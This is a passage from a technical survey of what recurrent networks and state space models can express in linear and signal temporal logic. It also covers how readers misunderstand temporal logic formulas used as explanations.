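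A negative weight has a similar effect. The update x' = tanh(−2x), started at 1, alternates between about −0.96 and 0.96, so a single neuron can recognise the words of even length. This neuron switches at every symbol, but to recognise words with an even number of a's, it would have to switch at each a and hold its state at each b. Knorozova and Ronca conjecture that no neuron of this kind can do both. A "second-order" neuron can, because it multiplies its state by the input. With x' = tanh(2·x·v), where v is −1 at an a and 1 at any other symbol, the sign of x gives the parity of the number of a's for words of any length.

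### Three resting points

The 2023 theorem covers only regular languages, so it does not rule out a positive-weight cascade that recognizes a non-regular language, which would have no formula either. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2024) closes this gap for languages with an identity element, a symbol that can be inserted anywhere in a word, any number of times, without changing whether the word belongs to the language. Every symbol except a is an identity element for F a, and the filler symbol a is one for the balanced parentheses.

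If a language has a neutral symbol, we can imagine a long run of it after each of the other symbols. During this run, each neuron approaches a resting point, a value of x with tanh(w·x + v) = x. With w = 2 and v = 0, the resting points are about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. Changing v moves them and may remove one or two, but there are never more than three. When there are three for w = 2, the lowest is always at or below −0.707, the highest is at or above 0.707, and the middle one is between these limits. So once we know the resting points of the earlier neurons, we can identify this neuron's resting point just by knowing whether it is low, middle or high.

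A three-state machine can thus replace the neuron, and an automaton with at most 3ⁿ states can replace a cascade of n neurons. The language the cascade recognises is therefore regular, and by the earlier theorem it is star-free, so no positive-weight cascade recognises balanced parentheses with a filler symbol. In practice the neuron stores one bit, because the middle resting point is unstable and the slightest disturbance drives the state away from it.

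This theorem is hard to apply because the symbol has to be neutral for the network itself, not just for the rule the network was supposed to learn. For the toy network with the factor 0.9, b is not neutral, even if someone trained the network on F a. The rule G(a → X b) has no neutral symbol, because inserting a c between an a and its b breaks the rule, and adding a b after a final a fixes the violation. The email pattern and the alternating bit protocol have no neutral symbol either. Knorozova and Ronca leave open what cascades can do beyond the regular languages when there is no neutral symbol.

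### A gate for "since"

State space models are recurrent networks that compete with transformers as the basis of language models. They update their state h linearly:

h_t = A(x_t)·h_{t−1} + B(x_t)

Here x_t is the current input, A is the gate and B is the increment. In a diagonal model, each coordinate of h has its own gate and doesn't mix with the others. Practical models stack several such layers, with nonlinear functions between them. The toy network with the factor 0.9 is a diagonal model with one coordinate. Its gate is 0 at an a and 0.9 at a b, and its increment is 1 at an a and 0 at a b.

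For the lower bound, Alsmann and colleagues turn a formula into a diagonal model, one subformula at a time. They use the version of LTL with past operators, which defines the same languages as standard LTL. The hardest operator to translate is "since". φ S ψ is true if ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every position after that. Equivalently, φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago.

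This definition has the same shape as the model's update. With 1 for true and 0 for false, φ supplies the gate and ψ the increment:

h_t = φ_t·h_{t−1} + ψ_t

The formula φ S ψ is true at position t exactly when h_t is above 0. The table evaluates a S b on the word cbaaca.

| Position | Symbol | Gate (is it an a?) | Increment (is it a b?) | h | a S b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
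| 2 | b | 0 | 1 | 1 | true |
| 3 | a | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 4 | a | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 5 | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 6 | a | 1 | 0 | 0 | false |

The c at position 5 closes the gate and erases the record of the b. For other formulas, φ and ψ can both be true at once and h can exceed 1, so the layer caps its output at 1.

"Yesterday", the past version of X, needs a gate of 1/4 at every symbol: h_t = h_{t−1}/4 + φ_t. Values of φ from two or more steps ago contribute at most 1/12 in total. If φ was true one step ago, h_t is between 1/4 and 1/3 or between 5/4 and 4/3. Otherwise, it is at most 1/12 or between 1 and 13/12. These ranges don't overlap, so the next part of the network can recover φ_{t−1} from h_t. The network needs one layer for each level of nesting in the formula and one coordinate for each subformula, plus a few for the symbols and a constant, so it is hardly larger than the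 formula.

### Why repetition ends in a constant

Alsmann and colleagues also prove that no diagonal model with fixed precision and non-negative gates recognises (aa)*, the even-length words made up only of a's. While the model reads a's, the gate and increment of each coordinate in the first layer stay the same. Because the gate is not negative, a larger h never gives a smaller next h, so the coordinate can only rise or only fall. With a fixed number of bits it has finitely many possible values, so it eventually stops changing. The second layer then receives a constant input, and the same argument applies to it and every layer above. The model's verdict therefore stops changing too, although it would have to alternate forever to recognise (aa)*.

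This result is stated for a single repeated symbol, but the argument extends to any repeated word u. Reading u applies several updates in a row. None of them reverses the order of two values, so their combination doesn't either. From one complete u to the next, a coordinate again can only rise or only fall until it stops changing. After enough repetitions, one more u changes nothing, whatever comes before or after the repeated block, and the number of bits limits how many repetitions this takes. A counter in the smallest DFA for the network's language would violate this, so that DFA is counter-free and an LTL formula for the language exists.

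The extended argument gives an upper bound without exceptions. It also covers cascades with positive recurrent weights, because tanh(w·x + v) with positive w never reverses the order of two values of x. It needs no neutral symbol, but it does require that rounding never reverses the order of two numbers and that the program applies the updates one after another. Programs that regroup the updates to run them in parallel may round differently.

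This guarantee holds only if precision is fixed. Sarrof and colleagues proved that diagonal models with non-negative gates can model a regular language if and only if it is star-free, but they allow integers of any size. With a gate of 1 and increments of 1 and −1, such a model can count parentheses, and no formula of linear temporal logic describes the resulting language. Alsmann and colleagues let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the word's length, which allows diagonal models to recognise every language that their counting logic defines.

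A model that can count a's without limit still can't tell whether their number is even. Sarrof and colleagues explain that the state contains the count, but typical nonlinear layers can't extract its remainder when divided by two, especially after normalisation has rescaled the values.

### Negative eigenvalues

Other gates can make the state alternate. In a time-invariant model, the gate is the same at every symbol, but it may be a full matrix that mixes the coordinates. Alsmann and colleagues use a matrix that swaps two coordinates, so a state that starts at (1, 0) alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is enough to recognise (aa)*. A matrix that moves a 1 around a cycle of m coordinates counts positions modulo m.

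The swap matrix has no negative entries, but −1 is one of its eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix scales certain vectors) because it turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1). The eigenvalues of a diagonal gate are its entries, so a diagonal model with non-negative gates has no negative eigenvalues.

A gate that is the same at every symbol can track how many symbols have passed, but not how many were a's. Sarrof and colleagues prove this for time-invariant models with complex-valued gates, provided that each gate rotates its coordinate by a rational number of degrees. Every coordinate then makes a whole number of full turns in some number of steps, W. If the a's are exactly W symbols apart, the alternation cancels out and the state settles as before.

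Time-invariant models may also be unable to express parts of LTL. Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that these models can't recognise a S b at fixed precision, because their gate doesn't depend on the input symbol. The conjecture is unproven, partly because rounding makes it hard to analyse coordinates that influence each other.

Parity becomes easy to compute if the gate can be negative and depend on the symbol. The state starts at 1 and is multiplied by −1 at each a and by 1 at any other symbol, with nothing added. Its sign then shows whether the number of a's is even. (Sarrof and colleagues print a gate of 0 for the other symbol, but this would erase the state.) None of the models with input-dependent gates in their 2024 survey allowed negative ones, and they suggest reconsidering this choice for tasks that involve periodic patterns. This is sensible advice for such tasks, but a model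 with negative gates is no longer guaranteed to have an equivalent formula.

The table shows how much depends on a single number. Each row is a model that reads strings over {a, b}, has a state with one coordinate, and accepts if the final state is above 0.5.

| Start | At an a | At a b | Accepted words | Size of an LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | set to 1 | multiply by 0.9 | an a among the last 7 symbols | 12 |
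| 0 | set to 1 | multiply by 0.999 | an a among the last 693 symbols | 698 |
| 0 | set to 1 | leave unchanged | an a anywhere | 2 |
| 1 | multiply by −1 | leave unchanged | even number of a's | none exists |
| 1 | multiply by −1 | multiply by −1 | even length | none exists |
| 0 | add 1 | subtract 1 | more a's than b's | none exists with exact arithmetic |

### Size and training

The first three models in the table all have a formula, but the second model's is too long to be useful to a reader. That model accepts an a followed by 692 b's and rejects an a followed by 693, so by the proof in the section on parity, any correct formula for it must nest at least 692 X operators.

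The theorems set no useful limit on the size of the formula. For a cascade of n neurons with a neutral symbol, the automaton has at most 3ⁿ states. With thirty neurons, the number of hidden units in Ghosh and Neider's LSTMs, that limit is about 200 trillion states, and a formula can be far larger than the automaton. LEXR might therefore time out even on a network from one of these architectures.

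An experiment by Sarrof and colleagues shows how large such descriptions can get. They trained Mamba, a diagonal state space model, on well-nested words with eight kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. With two layers, it was almost perfect on words of 700 to 1,400 symbols, about one to two times the length of the longest training words. This language is star-free, but its smallest DFA has about 1.2 billion states.

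If the architecture enforces the condition, the guarantee holds however the network is trained. Mamba computes its gates with an exponential function, and several related models use a sigmoid, so their gates can't become negative. Cascades need an extra step because ordinary training may produce a negative recurrent weight. A designer could write each recurrent weight as eʳ and train r instead. This would guarantee that a formula exists, but not that it is small. A weight just below 1 gives a neuron that slowly forgets, much like the second model in the table.

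The guarantee also means that the network can't learn some rules at all. Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on 27 languages with words of up to 50 symbols and tested it on words of up to 100. It was perfect on all eleven star-free languages, even on the longer words, but did poorly on the seven regular languages that are not star-free. On the nine languages that need counting, it was perfect up to length 50 and weaker beyond. LSTMs were perfect on all 27, so an engineer whose task might involve parity would have good reason to prefer an LSTM without the guarantee.

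Mamba's perfect scores don't show how large its formulas are. The second and third models in the table agree on words of up to 100 symbols, although their formulas have sizes 698 and 2.

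## Sensor readings and other numerical inputs

The networks discussed so far read symbols from a finite alphabet, but many recurrent networks read numbers, such as temperatures or heart signals, and return a score. LTL needs statements that are true or false at each step, so the user first has to turn the numbers into propositions, usually by choosing a threshold. Ghosh and Neider similarly replaced every letter in an email address with p, but their network read the p's too, so the formula could use the same information as the network. A network that reads temperatures can also use differences between values on the same side of the threshold, which the propositions don't record.

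### Three thresholds, three formulas

Suppose a network reads four numbers and adds each one to its state, which starts at 0. It accepts if the final state is above 10, so the decision depends only on whether the average reading is above 2.5. The table shows four series and the words we get by writing h for each reading above the threshold and l for any other.

| Series | Sum | Verdict | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
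|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 3, 2 | 11 | accept | hhhh | lhhl | lhll |
| 4, 3, 2, 2 | 11 | accept | hhhh | hhll | hlll |
| 3, 1, 3, 3 | 10 | reject | hlhh | hlhh | llll |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | 9 | reject | lhhh | llhh | llll |

With threshold 1, the smallest formula that fits is G h, "every reading is above 1". With threshold 2 it is X h, "the second reading is above 2", and with threshold 3 it is F h, "some reading is above 3". All three have size two and classify the four series correctly, but none of them involves a sum. Across the 1,296 possible series of whole-number readings from 0 to 5, G h agrees with the network 73.1% of the time, X h 67.8% and F h 63.3%. Rejecting every series would agree with the network 55.6% of the time.

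Adding data to the sample can make it impossible to fit. The network accepts 4, 3, 2, 2 and rejects 3, 3, 2, 2, but with threshold 2 both series become hhll. No formula of any size fits a sample that contains both, so LEXR's learner would search without finding one.

If the readings are whole numbers from 0 to 5, using several thresholds at once can give each number its own symbol. An exact formula then exists because it can list the 575 accepted series, although a reader would not recognise a sum in it. If the readings can be any real numbers, no finite set of thresholds is enough. The network rejects a series that adds up to exactly 10. If no reading in that series is on a threshold, we can raise one reading slightly without crossing a threshold. The network then accepts the series, but the symbols stay the same.

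Slopes cause the same problem. A network that accepts when the last reading is higher than the one before accepts 3, 4 and rejects 4, 3, but a threshold of 2 turns both into hh. The user can fix this by computing the difference between neighbouring readings, or a running average, and applying the threshold to that. But the user has to suspect in advance that the network responds to a slope or an average.

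### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, puts the numbers into the formula. Its basic statements are numerical predicates such as x > 2, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, give this example for a room temperature T, with time in minutes:

F[0,10](T ≥ 25 ∧ G[0,60] T ≥ 22)

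A formula can state that the room reaches 25 degrees within 10 minutes and then stays at 22 degrees or more for an hour. It can also combine predicates on different signals. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (2026) includes the formula (x₁ ≤ 0) U[0,5] G[0,2](x₂ ≥ 2), which means that x₁ stays at or below 0 until x₂ starts a run of three consecutive steps at 2 or more, and that this run starts at most five steps from now.

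STL also defines a number, called robustness, that measures how strongly a formula holds. The robustness of x > 2 at a given step is x − 2. Negation reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the minimum over its interval, and F takes the maximum.

The formula G[0,3](x > 2) means "x is above 2 now and for the next three steps". We can evaluate it on the signal 4, 3, 2.5, 5, 1, 4, with steps numbered from 0.

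| Start | Readings in the interval | x − 2 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 0 | 4, 3, 2.5, 5 | 2, 1, 0.5, 3 | 0.5 |
| step 1 | 3, 2.5, 5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 3, −1 | −1 |
| step 2 | 2.5, 5, 1, 4 | 0.5, 3, −1, 2 | −1 |

At step 0 the formula is true with a margin of 0.5, so it would stay true if every reading changed by less than 0.5. At steps 1 and 2 it is false because of the reading of 1. From step 3 on, the interval extends past the end of the signal, so computing a value requires a further convention. A robustness of 0 doesn't determine whether a formula is true. If x is 2, both x > 2 and x ≥ 2 have robustness 0, but only the second is true.

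### What the numbers repair

STL preserves magnitudes and expresses timing much more concisely than plain LTL. In an earlier example, a network accepted words with an *a* among the last 693 symbols, and its LTL formula had size 698. With a past operator and an interval, the same condition is P[0,692] a, and the interval shows directly how long an *a* affects the network's decision.

Signal temporal logic (STL) has the same limits on counting as LTL. When time advances in steps, F[0,3] φ is short for φ ∨ Xφ ∨ XXφ ∨ XXXφ, so intervals add no expressive power. If a signal takes only the values 1 and 3, every predicate depends only on which value the signal has, so any STL formula can be rewritten in LTL. LTL cannot express "an even number of readings are above 2", so STL cannot either.

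Sums also remain a problem, because a predicate refers only to the current values of the signals. The argument about finite sets of thresholds still applies, so no STL formula about the raw readings matches the network that adds them up. If the user supplies the running sum as a second signal, one predicate is enough.

Robustness also doesn't measure how confident the network is. For the adding network, a natural measure of confidence is the distance of the sum from 10. The series 4, 4, 4, 4 exceeds this limit by 6, while 5, 2, 2, 2 exceeds it by only 1. The formula F(x > 3) is true of both, but its robustness is 1 for the first series and 2 for the second, so the series with the lower confidence has the higher robustness.

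### A classifier built from formulas

Ferfoglia and colleagues use robustness in STELLE, a classifier for time series. It starts with a collection of small STL formulas, called concepts, which a program generates from templates whose syntax trees have at most five nodes. The program keeps a new formula only if its robustness values on a fixed set of signals differ enough from those of the formulas already kept.

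STELLE compares each input series with every concept, using a similarity measure based on robustness. It also computes how unusual the series' robustness would be for the other classes, and multiplies the two results. A small neural network then predicts the class. To explain a decision, STELLE estimates how much each concept contributed, selects the most influential ones, adjusts their thresholds, simplifies them and joins them with "and". A formula for a whole class joins several such explanations with "or".

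The experiments covered ten data sets from a public archive, including recordings of body movements, heart signals and brain signals. STELLE's mean accuracy was 0.64, while several competing methods reached 0.76 or more. STELLE did well on Epilepsy, with 0.94 against an average of 0.97 for the other methods, but on a four-class task with brain signals it scored 0.27, barely better than guessing. Ferfoglia and colleagues report no substantial loss in predictive performance, which seems too generous.

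The explanations were examined on three data sets, chosen because the analysis ran fastest on them. The table gives the average size of the explanations after simplification, counted in syntax tree nodes. Recall is the share of a class's series that satisfy the formula for that class, and specificity is the share of series from other classes that don't satisfy it.

| Data set | Nodes, single decision (correct) | Nodes, whole class | Recall | Specificity |
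|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 9.1 | 30.2 | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| ERing | 3.8 | 8.7 | 66.7% | 98.7% |
| Epilepsy | 9.2 | 101.8 | 74.6% | 93.9% |

The class formulas rarely accept a series from another class, but on BasicMotions they reject half of the series they should accept. Explanations of single decisions scored 100% on "separability", the share of training series from other classes on which the formula has the opposite truth value. This measure ignores other series in the same class, so a formula that is true of only the series it explains would also score 100%.

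Some of the printed formulas are easy to read. One explanation for ERing, F[30,40](x₁ ≥ 2.156), means that x₁ is at least 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40. Another is x₀ ≤ −1.9464. It has no temporal operator, so it concerns only the first reading, although Ferfoglia and colleagues read it as a statement about the whole early part of the series. Their formula for class 2 has three alternatives, but the second is redundant because it is the first with an added condition.

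STELLE is a readable classifier and does not explain an already trained recurrent network. Its formulas only approximate its own decisions, which the small neural network makes. Ferfoglia and colleagues derived the class formulas from the true labels of the training series, not from STELLE's predictions, so that the formulas would describe the classes without the model's biases. That is the wrong choice for anyone looking for the model's mistakes, because a systematic error might not show up in the formula.

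### Formulas for robot policies

In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) explain existing robot policies, the rules by which a robot chooses its actions. These policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning for three simulated tasks: capturing a flag, pushing a block to a target, and reaching a goal while avoiding a chaser. The paper does not describe any of the policies as recurrent.

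For each policy, the TLNET method receives 500 runs of the trained robot and 500 runs with random actions, and learns a formula that separates the two groups. The user supplies eight to ten predicates in advance, nearly all of them thresholds on distances. The formula has a task part, which begins with F, and a constraint part, which begins with G. Weights inside each part indicate each predicate's importance. TLNET discards predicates that behave alike in both groups, and removes small weights step by step.

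For the navigation task, the most frequent result was

F(robot at goal) ∧ G ¬(robot at chaser)

The formula appeared in seven of ten training runs. Accuracy, which measures how well the formula distinguishes a trained robot from a random one, was between 0.87 and 0.99 across all tasks and opponents. It doesn't measure whether the formula predicts what the robot will do next, and any other policy that reaches the goal safely would satisfy the same formula. In the pushing task, TLNET missed the rule that the gripper should not touch an obstacle, probably because such contact was rare in the data.

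The word "always" also needs care here. To make training easier, TLNET replaces the minimum in G with a weighted average that favours low values. With equal weights for all steps, as in the experiments, it is

Σ r_t · e^(−r_t/σ) / Σ e^(−r_t/σ)

where r_t is the robustness at step t and σ was 0.5. Suppose a condition has robustness 0.5 at 100 steps and −0.5 at one. The minimum is −0.5, so "always" is false, but the average is about 0.43. A robot could therefore hit the chaser once and still get a positive value for never hitting it.

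STONE, a competing method in the same comparison, is an extreme example. For the pushing task, it learned that the block is always at the target. Yuasa and colleagues point out that this can't be true throughout a run, yet the formula was 97% accurate. They computed STONE's formulas with the same kind of average, so "always" probably meant "most of the time". They leave user studies to future work.

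### Fitting a formula to a trained recurrent network

Hardly any published studies appear to fit an STL formula to an already trained LSTM or GRU and report the formula's fidelity. The closest work either converts the readings to symbols and extracts an automaton, or looks for STL conditions behind individual decisions of a black-box model.

More research goes in the opposite direction, from formula to network. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) constructs a recurrent controller to satisfy a given formula. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) computes robustness with recurrent cells that process the signal backwards, so that gradient-based training methods can use the robustness value.

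In the network that Fronda and Abbas built from temporal operators, the score is itself a robustness value. For "x has always been above 2", a cell only has to update

r_t = min(x_t − 2, r_{t−1})

On the signal 4, 3, 2.5, 5, 1, 4 this gives 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1. Training also sets the thresholds, so the user doesn't have to choose them. The formula preserves the network's confidence here only because the network was a formula from the start.

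LEXR's loop could be adapted to an ordinary LSTM that reads numbers. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) defines its task as learning a formula from signals labelled 1 or −1. If these labels came from the network instead of the data, the formula's accuracy would measure its fidelity to the network. The verifier's test and its PAC guarantee would still apply.

But as with the counting logic, the loop might never end even if a correct formula exists, because a threshold can be any real number. For a network that accepts when the first reading is above 2, the learner could propose 1.9, 1.99, 1.999 and so on without ever reaching 2. The verifier would soon accept one of these if readings that close to 2 were rare. The user could then check whether the formula's robustness ranks inputs in the same order as the network's score.

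## Whether people understand the formulas

A formula with perfect fidelity does not help a reader who misreads it. Ghosh and Neider chose LTL because they expect people to read it easily, and this expectation has some support. LTL needs no variables, whereas the first-order version of G(a → X b) needs three. LTL's operators also correspond to the ordinary words "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". Lutz and Neider add that many engineers already know the logic, and that formulas translate into natural language easily enough for lay people to understand the result. Both papers treat smaller formulas as easier to understand.

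Researchers have rarely tested whether people can interpret temporal logic formulas. For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that link temporal logic with interpretability and found 25 that claim people can interpret formal specifications. Three cited research on human understanding in support. None of the 25 had anyone other than its own authors interpret a formula.

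### Reading, writing and checking

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, ran the first detailed study of how people misunderstand LTL. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions for one another, which brought out likely errors. Later rounds put a selection of these questions to 57 students, to 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated formulas into English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and decided whether a given sequence of states satisfies a formula. The table shows the share of wrong answers. (The last row follows from the study's error counts.)

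| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Does this sequence satisfy the formula? | 12% | 3% | 14% |

These formulas were short, and all the participants had seen LTL before. Writing formulas was clearly the hardest task. LEXR users mostly read formulas, but they also have to write one as the query. A mistake in the query produces a correct answer to a question the user did not mean to ask.

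The students thought aloud so that the researchers could tell whether an error was a slip or came from a misconception about what an operator means. Several misconceptions appeared in every group, and two of them concerned "until".

Many people wrongly believe that a U b is also true when a holds to the end of the sequence and b never occurs. On the questions about sequences, this belief accounted for 29 wrong answers from the 57 students and 9 from the group of 11.

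Others believe that the left side has to become false when the right side becomes true. This makes no difference for a U b, because a and b cannot occur at the same position, but it matters when the operands are larger. For example, (F a) U b is true of ba because the first symbol is b, but a reader with this belief would look for a b with no a after it and reject the word.

Scope is another source of trouble. F a ∧ F b means that both symbols occur, in either order, while F(a ∧ F b) requires a b after an a. Only the position of a bracket tells the reader that the second F starts from the a. One answer in the study tried to express "red is on in exactly one state" as

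(¬red U red) ∧ F(red → X G ¬red)

The writer evidently wanted both halves of the formula to refer to the same red state, but nothing in it connects them. Greenman and colleagues, who know the logic well, point this out in their catalogue of misreadings and then misread the second half themselves. They say it requires a stretch without red after some red state. A single state with the red light off is enough to satisfy it, because an implication is true wherever its condition is false.

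Participants also left out G when they wrote formulas, and read formulas as if it were there when it wasn't. Many took red → X X X red for a rule about every state, although it applies only at the first. Some lost track of which state a nested X refers to. Ghosh and Neider made a similar mistake when they took five nested X's to mean the fifth position in a word rather than the sixth.

### Finite words

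Most courses teach LTL on infinite sequences, and interpreting formulas on finite ones leads to additional errors. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) gave a survey about the difference to two university classes of 22 and 18 students, and to 24 people reached through a research symposium on finite-trace logics. The students, who had just heard a lecture on the subject, made errors in 16% of their descriptions of formulas and in 21% and 25% of the formulas they wrote. For the symposium group, the figures were 20% and 34%.

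The symposium group did poorly, but many of them had only 15 minutes between talks, and only eleven said they knew the finite version in particular. For comparison, on an easier survey about infinite sequences, 31 students who had learned only from a textbook got 48% of descriptions and 66% of written formulas wrong.

One formula from the survey, with a for red and c for another colour, is close to

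G(a → X(c ∧ X a))

No finite word containing an a can satisfy the formula, though it looks like a description of the pattern a, c, a. Each a requires another a after it, which must satisfy the same rule, so the a's would have to go on forever. Seven answers to the original question missed this, including one that said the sequence needs at least three states.

Four people made the opposite mistake with a formula containing ¬X b, taking it to require a second symbol other than b. With the strong next, ¬X b is also true when there is no second symbol. LEXR uses the strong next throughout, so people reading its formulas face the same difficulties, and knowing LTL from verification may make them more likely to misread them.

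### Judging everything a formula allows

People who do well on single sequences may still fail to see what a formula permits overall. Siu and colleagues tested this with a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each question showed a starting position and a formula in signal temporal logic that restricted the blue team's movements. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfies the formula wins the game, some permitted plan loses, or no plan satisfies the formula.

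Of the 62 participants, 13 rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw a mixture of raw formulas, indented English versions, and decision trees across 30 questions. On average, they answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the formulas in the study were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to score 50%.

Participants tended to answer "valid". They recognised most of the valid formulas but usually failed to notice when a formula allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Familiarity with formal methods improved participants' scores a little and raised their confidence more, but those familiar with formal methods were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

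In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to get people to examine the formulas more carefully. They recruited 55 participants and divided most of them into three groups. A control group only judged the formulas. The other two groups also had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". One of these two groups received feedback from a program on whether each path satisfied the formula.

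| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time participants took for no clear benefit, since the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Without feedback, about a third of the paths violated the formula they were meant to illustrate. The overall average accuracy of 65% is not an improvement on the 45% in the earlier study, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three.

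### From specifications to explanations

None of these participants saw an explanation of a recurrent network. They judged rules for lights, locomotives and game pieces, so the percentages don't carry over to explanations of networks. Some uses of LEXR are easier for the reader. Predicting how the network will classify a particular word is the kind of task people did best, and a program can check the answer instantly. Words with one symbol at a time also leave less room for error than panels where several lights can be on together.

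An engineer checking whether the network has learned a safe rule has a harder task, similar to the one in the capture-the-flag study. The engineer has to think of any unwanted words that the formula permits. The bias towards "valid" is worrying here, because the explanation is often meant to reveal that the network is wrong.

LEXR's formulas are probably harder to understand than those in the studies. Teachers and students wrote the survey questions to express some recognisable idea, but LEXR's learner isn't designed to do this and returns formulas like G(X(c U b) U (b ∨ c)). An engineer also has to remember that the formula only approximates the network, whereas a specification is itself the rule.

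The studies don't settle whether formulas or automata are easier to read, because none of them showed readers an automaton. The decision trees come closest, but a decision tree has no loops, and readers can't trace a word through it. A useful experiment would give some readers a formula, some an equivalent automaton and some both, then ask them to predict verdicts and to find an accepted word that breaks a stated requirement. It would need to include rules like the alternating bit protocol, where the automaton looks better, and rules like "no purchase after emptying the cart", where the formula does. For now, the claim that formulas are easier to read than automata rests on the intuition of people who work with formulas.

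### Equal size, unequal difficulty

Formula size is supposed to stand in for difficulty, so two formulas of the same size ought to be about equally hard. Prasad, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, use a pair that makes a good test. The task is to express that a blue light turns on exactly once. Written with b for blue, the right answer on infinite sequences and a common wrong one are

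¬b U (b ∧ X G ¬b) and F(b ∧ X G ¬b)

Both formulas have size six and share the subformulas b, ¬b, G ¬b, X G ¬b and the conjunction, differing only in the outermost operator. The first allows no b before the one it describes, while the second allows any number, because F only requires the conjunction to hold at some point, which can be the last b.

| Word | Number of b's | ¬b U (b ∧ X G ¬b) | F(b ∧ X G ¬b) |
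|---|---|---|---|
| aba | 1 | true | true |
| baba | 2 | false | true |
| ab | 1 | false | false |

In the finite-trace study and its companion surveys, 14 people, including some from the symposium, wrote the second formula when they meant "exactly once". People who write it with that meaning presumably read it that way too, but no study has measured how often people misread each formula.

The last row is also easy to misread. Both formulas wrongly reject ab, because the strong next requires another symbol after the b. The correct formula for finite words is ¬b U (b ∧ ¬X F b), which has size seven. If the sample contains no word ending in its only b, a learner that prefers small formulas would therefore choose one that wrongly rejects ab.

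The second formula also has an equivalent of the same size, F b ∧ G F ¬b. On finite words, both mean that there is a b and that the last symbol is not a b. Which is easier to understand depends on the reader. Someone who knows how G F works on finite words will understand the new version at once, but someone trained only on infinite sequences will not.

The larger experiments give little support to the idea that larger formulas are harder to understand, although they don't refute it. Siu and colleagues varied the number of symbols from 17 to 49 and Hurley and colleagues from 43 to 97, and the number of symbols didn't predict the number of correct answers in either study. Siu and colleagues saw a slight tendency towards more errors on larger formulas and think that stronger influences may have hidden the effect. All of these formulas were longer than most of LEXR's. In the follow-up, only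 32% of answers to the hardest question were correct. That question contained a negation, but so did other questions of the same length or shorter, and people did about as well on those as on the rest.

Nobody will understand a formula with 500 subformulas, but among formulas with five to ten, the choice of operators probably matters more than size. Greenman and colleagues suggest that tools should warn about an F or G inside the left operand of U, because people who write such formulas usually mean something else. Two of LEXR's formulas for the parentheses network, including the one for the whole language, contain this construction or something close to it. A learner could penalize this construction and so select a slightly larger formula in a familiar form.

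### Translation into English

The most popular remedy is to give the reader an English sentence instead of a formula. Participants in the capture-the-flag study preferred the English version to the other formats, but they did not answer significantly more questions correctly with it. Hurley and colleagues deliberately left English out of their experiment. They cite earlier work by Vinter and Loomes, which found that readers of specifications in ordinary language are tempted to guess the meaning from everyday usage instead of working it out.

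Translating a formula into English operator by operator doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand, partly because words like "until" are ambiguous. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) contrast two sentences that use the word. If a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it may well stay there afterwards. If its motor is on until it reaches the destination, most people assume that the motor then stops. A program that translates U as "until" leaves the reader with this ambiguity. Ghosh and Neider's operator-by-operator paraphrase of the parentheses formula is as hard to follow as the formula itself.

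A better translation of a U b describes the accepted words, as in "the word begins with zero or more a's followed by a b". To produce it, a program has to recognise what the whole formula means, which is easy for a U b but hard for most of the formulas LEXR returns after a time-out. The claim that translation is straightforward is therefore true of the formulas' grammar but much less true of their meaning.

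### Example words

Participants in the follow-up experiment had to invent their own examples, so the results do not show that supplied examples would fail to help. When a formula was invalid, those who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it but did not think of a path that satisfied it and still lost. A program can choose more useful examples, namely words for which the formula and a likely misreading give different results. For six formulas, such words are easy to find by hand.

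| Formula | Likely misreading | Revealing word | Formula | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a U b | the a's may continue to the end | aaa | reject | accept |
| a → X b | a b directly follows every a | cac | accept | reject |
| F a ∧ F b | an a occurs and a b after it | ba | accept | reject |
| F(a ∧ X G ¬a) | there is exactly one a | aac | accept | reject |
| ¬X b | there is a second symbol, and it is not b | c | accept | reject |
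| G(a → X(c ∧ X a)) | each a starts the pattern a, c, a | aca | reject | accept |

For LEXR, the program should also run the network on these words. If the network and the formula classify a word differently, the reader learns that the formula is wrong about the network on that word, which is more important than learning what an operator means.

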